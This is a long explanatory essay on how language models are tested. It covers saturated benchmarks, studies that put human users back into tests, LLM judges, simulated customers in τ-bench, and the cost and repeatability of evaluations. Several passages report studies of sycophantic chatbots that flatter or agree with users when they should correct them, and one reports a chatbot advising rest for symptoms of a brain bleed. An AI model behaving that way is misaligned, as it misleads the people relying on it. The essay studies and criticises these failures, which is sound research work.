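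Chess and poker are much harder to saturate, because a player can go wrong in many more ways. A poker player who follows an equilibrium strategy still wins money from an opponent who makes mistakes, so poker still separates strong models from weak ones. But two players who both come close to equilibrium will roughly break even, which makes them hard to rank. The strongest chess programs already draw so many games from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced openings.

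Kaggle can respond to saturation by changing the rules or adding games, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues designed the platform to make this easy. The clembench team and quiz builders can also replace an exhausted test with a harder one, but a good competitive game lasts longer because the opponents get stronger without anyone having to write new questions. Games such as Werewolf may last longest, because a player has to persuade other players who are also improving, and no fixed strategy is known to work against all of them.

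## Do tests without people predict use by people?

Even a test without leaked answers, cheating or saturation can be a poor guide to how useful a model will be. The user decides what to tell the model, then has to understand its reply and act on it. Quizzes and self-play games leave the user out. Cheaper versions of voting, and many tests of customer service, replace the user with another language model. Several research teams have put people back into tests to see how much difference this makes.

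### Patients with a chatbot

Researchers from the University of Oxford tested this for medical advice in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, 1,298 people in Britain each received one scenario. They had to say what the illness might be and whether to treat it at home, see a GP, go to an emergency department or call an ambulance. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used any method they liked, such as an internet search.

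The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | about 43% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse than the control group at identifying the illness, and no better at deciding what to do about it.

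The chat records help explain why. The models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. People had often left out symptoms. At most 34.5% of users then gave a relevant condition in their own answer, a drop at least as large as the first. Grading only the model's reply against an answer key would miss everything that goes wrong between the reply and the person's decision.

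Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes two people who were given the scenario about bleeding on the brain. One reported a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. The other described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model recommended lying down in a dark room.

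Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the 94.9% figure for models alone is somewhat misleading, because the people who wrote the prompts probably knew how to use language models. This is a fair objection to treating the figure as what a chatbot offers the public, but it applies equally to medical benchmarks, whose questions also come from experts. The Oxford team compared its results with the models' scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models did better on the exam than people did with the models' help. In some, the model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%.

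The gap is much smaller for the course of action, about 13 points, because the models weren't very good at that even with the full scenario. All three models are also old now, and a newer one might ask about the missing symptoms, which would reduce the first loss but not necessarily the second.

### Exam questions as conversations

In the *Nature Medicine* study, people and models answered in somewhat different ways. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made a closer comparison in *ChatBench* by turning multiple-choice questions from MMLU into conversations. They chose 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and used Gema and colleagues' audit to avoid faulty ones. In the main study, 650 people answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot running on either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They could type whatever they liked to the chatbot, and they earned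 ten cents for each correct answer. About half of them had to try each question on their own before they could use the chatbot.

The researchers tested the models alone on the same questions, 50 times each, in two ways. When a model could reply only with a letter, as on many leaderboards, its accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from the accuracy of people using it. When it could answer freely, the difference was 10 points. A good part of the mismatch therefore comes from the answer format, which a tester can change without recruiting anyone.

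GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when both gave free-form answers without a user. With users, its lead was 9 points if people went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they tried the question themselves first. The test without users ranked the models correctly, but the gap it showed was much larger than the benefit people got from using the stronger one. One reason is that people sometimes noticed when a chatbot was wrong, and Llama made more mistakes for them to notice. People using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 15% and 57%.

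Only 34% of the conversations fit the benchmark's assumption that the person gives the model the question almost word for word, the model answers it and the person submits that answer. To see what went wrong in the others, Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer, all about questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out a necessary number.

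So most of the loss here happened before the reply, while the Oxford participants lost at least as much after it as before it. The exam may have made the reply easier to use, because someone with four options can look for the one that matches, whereas a patient may have to choose between several illnesses that the chatbot mentions.

### Language models in place of voters

The best-known evidence for replacing voters with an LLM judge comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six models answered 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

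These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When ties are included and the changed verdicts are counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 still did as well as a person, but some of the comparisons were easy. It agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was far better than the other, and about 70% of the time when the models were close.

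The same experiments showed that a wrong answer could mislead a judge that should have recognised the error. In a small test with ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. When it first worked out its own answer and used that as a reference, it did so in only 3.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with harder material in *DSArena*. On their site, people upload their own data and say what they want to know, and two anonymous models each write a full analysis, averaging 13 pages. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. The researchers then had three language models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro) judge 500 of the pairs of reports. Each judge agreed with the human vote 66% or 67% of the time; chance would give 50%.

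Only one person voted on each pair, so nobody knows how often two users would have agreed. In Chiang and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena, experts agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. If people disagree about data analysis to a similar extent, the judges fall perhaps ten percentage points short of a person standing in for the user, rather than a third short.

But the judges' disagreements with people were partly systematic. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges more often chose the report whose author had made more use of software tools. Rankings based on the judges' verdicts had Spearman correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking based on the same 500 human votes. Each model appeared about 83 times in this sample, so chance accounts for some of the difference in rank.

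In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. In one case, a user preferred an analysis of survival times with stronger charts. Two judges objected that it treated a statistically insignificant result as showing that two groups were the same, a mistake the other report avoided.

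The judges usually picked the more correct reports, but they had also decided which reports were more correct, so their picks are weak evidence that judges favor correctness and voters favor pictures. With 37 cases, the human figure also has a margin of error of about 16 points, so people may have chosen the two kinds of report equally often. Even if they did, their votes would be a poor way to choose a model for statistical work.

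Long conversations are difficult for judges too. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected more than 36,000 human ratings of turns in dialogues by professional script writers. They found that LLM judges without a reference did not reliably match the experts' ratings. Combining several kinds of judgement improved the correlation by about 30%.

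In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a model's predictions to give a new model a provisional rating within hours, while votes are still coming in. This is safer than replacing voters altogether with an artificial judge, because Arena can check the estimate against the votes that follow.

### A simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer and answer the agent's questions. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for reading and changing its database, while the model playing the customer receives a description of that customer and what they want.

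One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more, and she wants to know both amounts. In the description, she is also in debt, sad and very brief. The agent has to find out what she wants, tell her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and process only the return.

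The conversation can take any course, but at the end a program checks that the database is in the one correct state and that the agent's messages contain both amounts. τ-bench therefore combines an interactive task with a reference for the outcome. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass doesn't guarantee good service, since an agent could process the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm it.

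Customers need an agent to work every time, so τ-bench also reports pass^*k*, the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), which the researchers average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds 8 times out of 10 has a pass^2 of 28/45, or 62%. Its pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is 98%. In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Attempts differ partly because the simulated customer words its requests differently each time, so how well pass^*k* predicts reliability with real customers depends on whether that variation resembles the variation between people.

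### Do simulated customers behave like people?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 tasks with 451 people playing the customers, and again with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. Here is how GPT-4o compared with people when it played the customer:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
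| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Messages with polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A program identified most of these features from word lists and patterns, so the percentages are approximate, but the differences are large. Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while people waited for the agent to ask. People complained when something went wrong, whereas simulators politely tried something else.

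The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions. Stronger models weren't reliably better simulators. Telling GPT-5 mini about the differences between simulators and people made some of its behaviour more realistic, but in a trial on 50 tasks it resembled people less overall.

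People also disagreed with the program that checks the database. They said that 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it had passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. People's judgments can be wrong, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. Earlier audits had also found faults in some of the tasks. But a company that wants satisfied customers evidently can't rely on the database check alone.

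The choice of simulator can affect an agent's score as much as an improvement in the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers in 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. They measured difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, it had failed all five runs, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

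Even a perfect simulator would have produced part of the first difference. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks probably looked impossible only by chance. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way, though it is based on only three tasks.

People also differ in ways that one simulated customer can't reproduce. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The overall difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI.

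The causes of failure were different too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5% of the conversations with people and 48.9% of those with simulators. With people, the cause was more often a misunderstanding or an incomplete request from the customer. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's use of tools when the agent needed to get better at asking questions.

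Both studies still used people who were playing a part. A real shopper can decide the offer isn't worth it, while the instructions in τ-bench fix what the customer wants. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out this limit and compares simulators with real purchases instead.

### Can a better simulator solve the problem?

Training a simulated user on conversations from the same task helps it predict how well people will do. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the people in their study and compared its success on each question with theirs. For conversations with GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.41 before training and 0.63 after training on real conversations about other questions. The untrained simulator greatly overestimated people's success because it didn't make their mistakes. It was a worse guide than giving GPT-4o the question directly, which had a correlation of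 0.49, so adding a simulated user doesn't necessarily make a test more realistic.

A simulator can also mislead a developer who uses it for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an assistant that trained on conversations with a role-playing model and earned higher rewards from it. But people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, give or take 4.2 points, which isn't detectably different from an even split. Tests with simulators the assistant hadn't trained with revealed the same problem, so developers can catch some of these failures before they recruit people for a study.

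Other faults are hard to catch without people. A simulator can sound like a person and still judge agents unfairly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made a simulated user favour one agent in its feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but all four test suites meant to check simulators missed the bias.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

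Researchers who bring people back into a test still have to decide what to ask them. A person may prefer a reply because she likes it, even if it didn't help her. Flattery is the clearest case, and researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them when it should correct them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave four groups of participants different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy first and disagree when it had reason to, another was told to flatter users mildly, and the most flattering version was told to agree with users even when they were wrong. The fourth had no such instructions. They also tested the versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a simulated user who repeatedly pushed for a different answer. Under this pressure, the accuracy-first version was right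 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions and 198 others get feedback on their emails from one. People rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They also trusted it less than they trusted the ordinary model. An LLM grader rated the emails about equally good in every group.

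The study shows that people can dislike the manner of a model that keeps its position when they disagree with it. It doesn't show that they would prefer a falsehood to the truth, because the participants weren't rating the wrong answers from TruthfulQA. Extra flattery didn't raise ratings above those of the ordinary model, which suggests that disagreement lowered ratings more than praise raised them.

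One experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is closer to an arena vote. In it, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to feel that it understood them, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a flattering model 6% to 9% more, even though it could worsen their judgement.

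The effect is weaker in real votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena and two other collections of human preferences. The winning replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. Models have little opportunity to flatter voters who ask for a recipe or code, so the risk is greatest for questions about people's own opinions and conduct.

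### Checking the facts behind a vote

Arena's second leaderboard, launched in July 2026, counts accuracy as well as votes. A program extracts the claims from both replies in a contest, and AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The reply with the higher average likelihood wins on accuracy, and a larger gap counts as a larger win. Arena then fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to the votes and the accuracy results, giving accuracy a weight of 25% by default. Readers see this ranking only if they switch it on.

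By then Arena had checked more than 2 million claims, and 87% of those in the text arena were true. Models that won more votes tended to be only slightly more accurate, and most of the top models lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. OpenAI's models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Arena's explanation is that a long reply full of facts can look thorough and win a vote while containing more errors.

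The correction solves part of the problem. It averages the truth of a reply's claims, so a reply with two false claims out of twenty does as well as one with one false claim out of ten, though it gives the reader twice as many errors. About a quarter of the text contests had no claim that a web search could check. A search can't check "You were right to be angry with your sister", for example, so the ranking offers little protection against flattery about personal matters. The checkers are themselves language models, although Arena adjusts their estimates using claims whose truth it has already established.

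A more direct way to find out whether a model helps is to compare what people can do with and without it. The Oxford study used a control group to do this and found that the chatbots made people worse at identifying an illness. Chang and colleagues had some participants answer every question alone before consulting the chatbot, which allowed them to compare each of these participants' answers with and without it. With the chatbot's help, these participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. An arena could produce such figures only if it also asked visitors what they would have done without the reply and could check what they said.

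## Cost, repeatability and running offline

The Oxford team recruited 1,298 people to find out how well chatbots help patients, and few testers could afford to do that for every new model. A program can mark a quiz for almost nothing, but someone has to write the quiz first. A fair comparison of the three approaches therefore separates the cost of building a test, of running it on one more model and of keeping it current:

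| Cost | Reference-based | Preference-based | Interaction-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the test | High: people write and check every item | High: the operator needs a site and a large public | Moderate: a designer writes rules and a scoring program |
| One more model | Low: one run through the items | Thousands of new votes | Low in self-play, high if the model has to play every rival |
| Keeping it current | High: new items need new answers | Low: visitors bring new questions | Low for new instances, moderate for new games |

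The cost of writing a test matters less as more models take it. If a test costs $100,000 to write and 500 models take it, that is $200 per model.

### The price of a question

Running a fixed test on a model of a given ability has become much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The test has 198 questions, so the price of a full run at that level fell from about $59 to 8 cents.

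Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price fell by an average of 47% a quarter across five benchmarks. At that rate, about 8% of the original price (0.53⁴) is left after a year, a 13-fold drop. The price fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems but 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles.

These figures are for a fixed score, but a tester evaluating the newest model has to pay that model's price. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), running frontier models has become more expensive even as the price per token has fallen. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists Claude Fable 5 in September 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Falling prices help more with an LLM judge or a simulated user, because a tester can keep using a model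 of the same ability for those jobs.

Testers can also save money by asking fewer questions. The simplest way is to pick items at random, but this makes the score less precise. A score of 80% has a margin of error of 2.5 points on 1,000 items and 7.8 points on 100.

A well-chosen subset loses less, because many items provide little information about a new model. Suppose every recent model has answered 600 of the 1,000 items correctly. The tester can give the new model credit for those and run only the other 400, which cuts the bill by 60% if all items cost the same. If the new model would have missed 1% of the skipped items, its score will be 0.6 percentage points too high. Some of the remaining items may also be redundant, because models that got one right nearly always got the others right. The tester can keep one item from each such group and give it the weight of the whole group.

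This only works if new models fail on the same questions as old ones. A model with an unusual weakness could miss questions that all earlier models answered correctly, so it is worth running the full set from time to time.

### How many votes separate two models

Arena's visitors vote for free, but it takes a great many of them to separate two good models. When two models are almost equal, the standard error of a win rate over *n* direct votes is √(0.25/*n*). To tell a win rate of 51% from 50%, the margin of error, 1.96 standard errors, can be no more than one percentage point:

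*n* = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.01)² ≈ 9,600

Even 9,600 votes may be too few. If the true win rate is 51%, the observed rate will fall below 51% about half the time, and the difference won't be significant. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 19,600 votes. The experts who checked Chatbot Arena's votes for Chiang and colleagues took three to five minutes per contest. At that speed, 9,600 judgements would take 480 to 800 hours.

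Arena's 9.2 million votes come to only about 100 for each possible pair of models, so its ranking relies heavily on indirect comparisons. The top three in the first week of September, as IT之家 lists them, show how precise the results are:

| Model | Rating | Margin of error | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 | ±5 | 27,189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1,505 | ±4 | 72,099 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (new that week) | 1,504 | ±11 | 2,906 |

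Each model's vote count is its total against all opponents. The gap between the first two models was 2 points, and if the errors are independent, the margin of error on that gap is √(5² + 4²), or about 6 points. The newcomer could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to about ninth.

Collecting more votes reduces the margin of error slowly. At the beginning of August, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 with a margin of ±6 on 17,799 votes. Five weeks and 9,390 votes later, the margin was ±5. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so halving the ±5 margin would take four times as many votes, or about 82,000 more. Collecting them at the same pace would take another ten months, and Anthropic had already entered the model's successor.

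The two Gemini models that led in November were just as hard to separate. In its weekly summaries, IT之家 reported a gap of 4 points for the week ending 15 November and 7 points for the week after, and treated both as too small to rank one model above the other.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined the precision of rankings by asking how few votes they could delete to change the model in first place. There are too many combinations of votes to try them all, so their program estimates how much each vote contributes to the leader's advantage over a rival, deletes the votes that contribute most, and recalculates the ranking to check that the order has changed. It can miss a small set of votes that would work, but any set it reports does change the ranking.

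Deleting two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) in a public Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly affect rankings under the Bradley–Terry model. Another language model, prompted to examine the two votes, rated them as untypical of what users would prefer.

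A margin of error measures how much the ranking would vary if a different random sample of visitors had voted. Huang and colleagues looked instead for the two votes whose deletion would be most damaging. Deleting two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing, and the chance of picking exactly those two is about one in 1.65 billion. Similarly, two voters can decide a very close election even if the count is accurate.

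The result therefore shows mainly that the top two models were almost tied. It doesn't show that votes are an especially unreliable kind of evidence. Basketball results don't depend on anyone's preferences, yet deleting 17 of 109,892 professional games (0.015%) also changed the top team. The percentage is also small partly because the data set is large. If a model led by one item on a 164-item quiz, deleting two items that only the leader got right would change the order too, but those items would make up 1.2% of the test.

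MT-Bench was much more robust, since it took 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.74%) to change its top model. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench compared only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would have the same effect. Huang and colleagues also found that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores.

The worst case matters more if someone tries to manipulate the ranking, because a manipulator can choose which votes to add. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks. Careless votes do much less damage per vote. In another study they cite, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

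### What a game costs

Clembench is cheap enough to run on every new version of a model. Schlangen and colleagues report that running all 817 text instances with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 360 minutes on two Nvidia A100 AI processors. That is 12 processor-hours, or $24 at an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour. Building a simple new game can take as little as two to three hours, because the software already handles prompting, record-keeping and scoring.

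Hakimov and colleagues used list prices to calculate the cost of running models that companies sell by the token. Their English run of 400 episodes cost $24.70 for GPT-5.4, $30.60 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.52 for the small open-weight Gemma 4. The whole study, with nine models and 30 languages, cost $2,949. A low cost can be misleading, though, because a model that breaks the rules early ends the game and uses fewer tokens.

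Longer games cost disproportionately more. A language model doesn't remember the previous turn, so the game master has to send it the conversation so far each time. If every turn adds *m* tokens, the model reads *m* tokens on the first turn, 2*m* on the second and so on, for a total over *T* turns of

*m* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2

With 200 tokens per turn, a 10-turn game requires the model to read 11,000 tokens and a 20-turn game 42,000, so doubling the length almost quadruples the reading. Many companies charge less for text their systems have recently processed, which reduces the cost of rereading earlier turns but doesn't eliminate it.

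Poker combines long histories with a need for many games. In Kaggle Game Arena, each model receives the full text of all earlier hands in a 100-hand sequence every time it makes a decision. Suppose a hand adds 150 tokens to the history and each player makes three decisions per hand. One player then reads about 2.2 million tokens of history per sequence. Over the tournament's 900,000 hands, the players together would read about 40 billion, which would cost $40,000 at $1 per million. (The assumptions are only for illustration.)

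The tournament had to be this large because luck strongly affects poker results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that over 180,000 hands, GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 7. An earlier online contest gave each model about 3,800 hands. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so after 3,800 hands it would have been about 48, too wide to show that GPT-5.2 was better than break-even.

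A fixed schedule also wastes games. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 split theirs evenly, yet both pairs played the same number of hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues want a schedule that gives more games to pairs whose order is uncertain. Under the present one, an eleventh poker model would have to play all ten others, adding 200,000 hands, whereas a new model in clembench only has to play itself.

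Cost also varies by language. Hakimov and colleagues found that the median language other than English cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. One reason for the higher cost is how models split words into tokens. English averages about 1.4 tokens per word with nearly every model, while Maltese averages about 3.0.

The researchers conclude that speakers of languages such as Finnish and Maltese pay roughly twice as much as English speakers for the same task, but their own bills for the games show a smaller difference. GPT-5.4's run cost 22% more in Finnish than in English and 34% more in Maltese, perhaps because much of a game consists of grids, labels and other text that isn't ordinary prose. Tokens per word also don't fully explain why GPT-5.4's run cost $32.10 in Latvian but $53.60 in Lithuanian, since words in both languages are split into many tokens. Longer replies or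 longer games may account for the rest.

### Three meanings of "offline"

Calling a test "offline" can mean that it needs no human participants, that it uses no outside service, or that the model has no internet access during the test. A test can be offline in one sense but not another. For example, two copies of GPT-5.4 can play Taboo without people or web access, but every move still goes through OpenAI's computers.

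| Meaning | Reference-based | Preference-based | Interaction-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human participants | Yes | No, unless a model replaces the voters | Yes, in self-play |
| No outside service | Yes, with a local model and checker | Only with a private panel | Yes, if every player runs locally |
| No internet access for the model | Yes, for most quizzes | Yes, for ordinary chat | Yes, for closed games, but harder for agents |

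Whether a model is a good substitute for a voter is a separate question from whether the substitution is possible.

Running without an outside service matters most to developers with an unreleased model. They may want to test a half-trained version every few days without showing it to strangers, even under a codename. Clembench can run open-weight models on the tester's own machines, and Schlangen and colleagues have added software that lets a person play against the model locally. A quiz with exact matching is just as easy to keep private. If the answers need a judge, the small Qwen3 model that Chandak and colleagues tried can also run locally. When it had the reference answer, it graded mathematics answers almost as well as a much larger model.

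The same applies to confidential data. A hospital that wants to test a model on patients' records may not be allowed to send them to another company, and certainly can't post them in a public arena. It can run an open-weight model on its own computers. If a model is available only through its developer's service, nobody else can run any of these tests entirely in-house.

The third meaning matters mainly for agents. With internet access, an agent can look up an answer during the test or submit a form on a real website, so a tester may want to disconnect it.

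A multiple-choice exam or a round of Taboo works just as well offline. A test of an agent that books travel or files forms needs copies of the websites to run offline. Copies protect outsiders from the agent's mistakes, and the tester can reset them so that every model starts from the same pages. But someone has to build them, and they may leave out the broken links, pop-ups and sudden changes that make the real web difficult.

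### Why an exact repeat is hard

Even a test that runs on a single computer can give different results when run again. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most probable token, while at 1 it picks each token with the probability it has assigned to it. Hakimov and colleagues used a temperature of 1, ran the test once in each language and did not fix the seed, a starting number that makes the random choices repeatable when reused.

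Random choices affect games more than quizzes. A different word in a quiz answer affects one item, but a different clue in Taboo can change the partner's guess and every turn after it. Schlangen and colleagues argue that slight differences are unlikely to affect a score averaged over many instances. That is reasonable for the overall score but less so for a single game's score. The negotiation game, for example, had only ten episodes per language, so one extra failure lowers its completion rate in that language by 10 percentage points.

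The best remedy is to run the test several times and report the spread. Five English runs of GPT-5.4 would cost about $125. Five runs of the whole 30-language study would cost nearly $15,000. Each model took two to four days, so five runs would take 10 to 20 days per model.

A different tester can repeat a quiz and get fairly close to the original score. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond with the scores developers had published. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%. The published and measured scores were 71.1% and 70.7% for Qwen 3, and 48.6% and 51.3% for Mistral Large. None of these differences was larger than one standard error, although they cover only one benchmark.

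Once a developer has changed or withdrawn a model, testers can't repeat a run on it unless it is an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run again years later. In contests, new models can't play against a withdrawn one, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues warn that old and new ratings may become hard to compare. The clembench group publishes the transcripts of all its benchmark runs, so other researchers can score an old game again even if they can't replay it.

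Votes are the hardest to repeat because Arena can't bring back the same voters. Even if the woman who asked for an explanation of "ugly" returned, her second vote wouldn't be independent of the first, because she has seen both replies and the models' names. New visitors would bring different questions and perhaps higher standards. Researchers can still repeat the calculation if the votes are public. Huang and colleagues ran their check on about 50,000 old votes in under three minutes on a personal computer.
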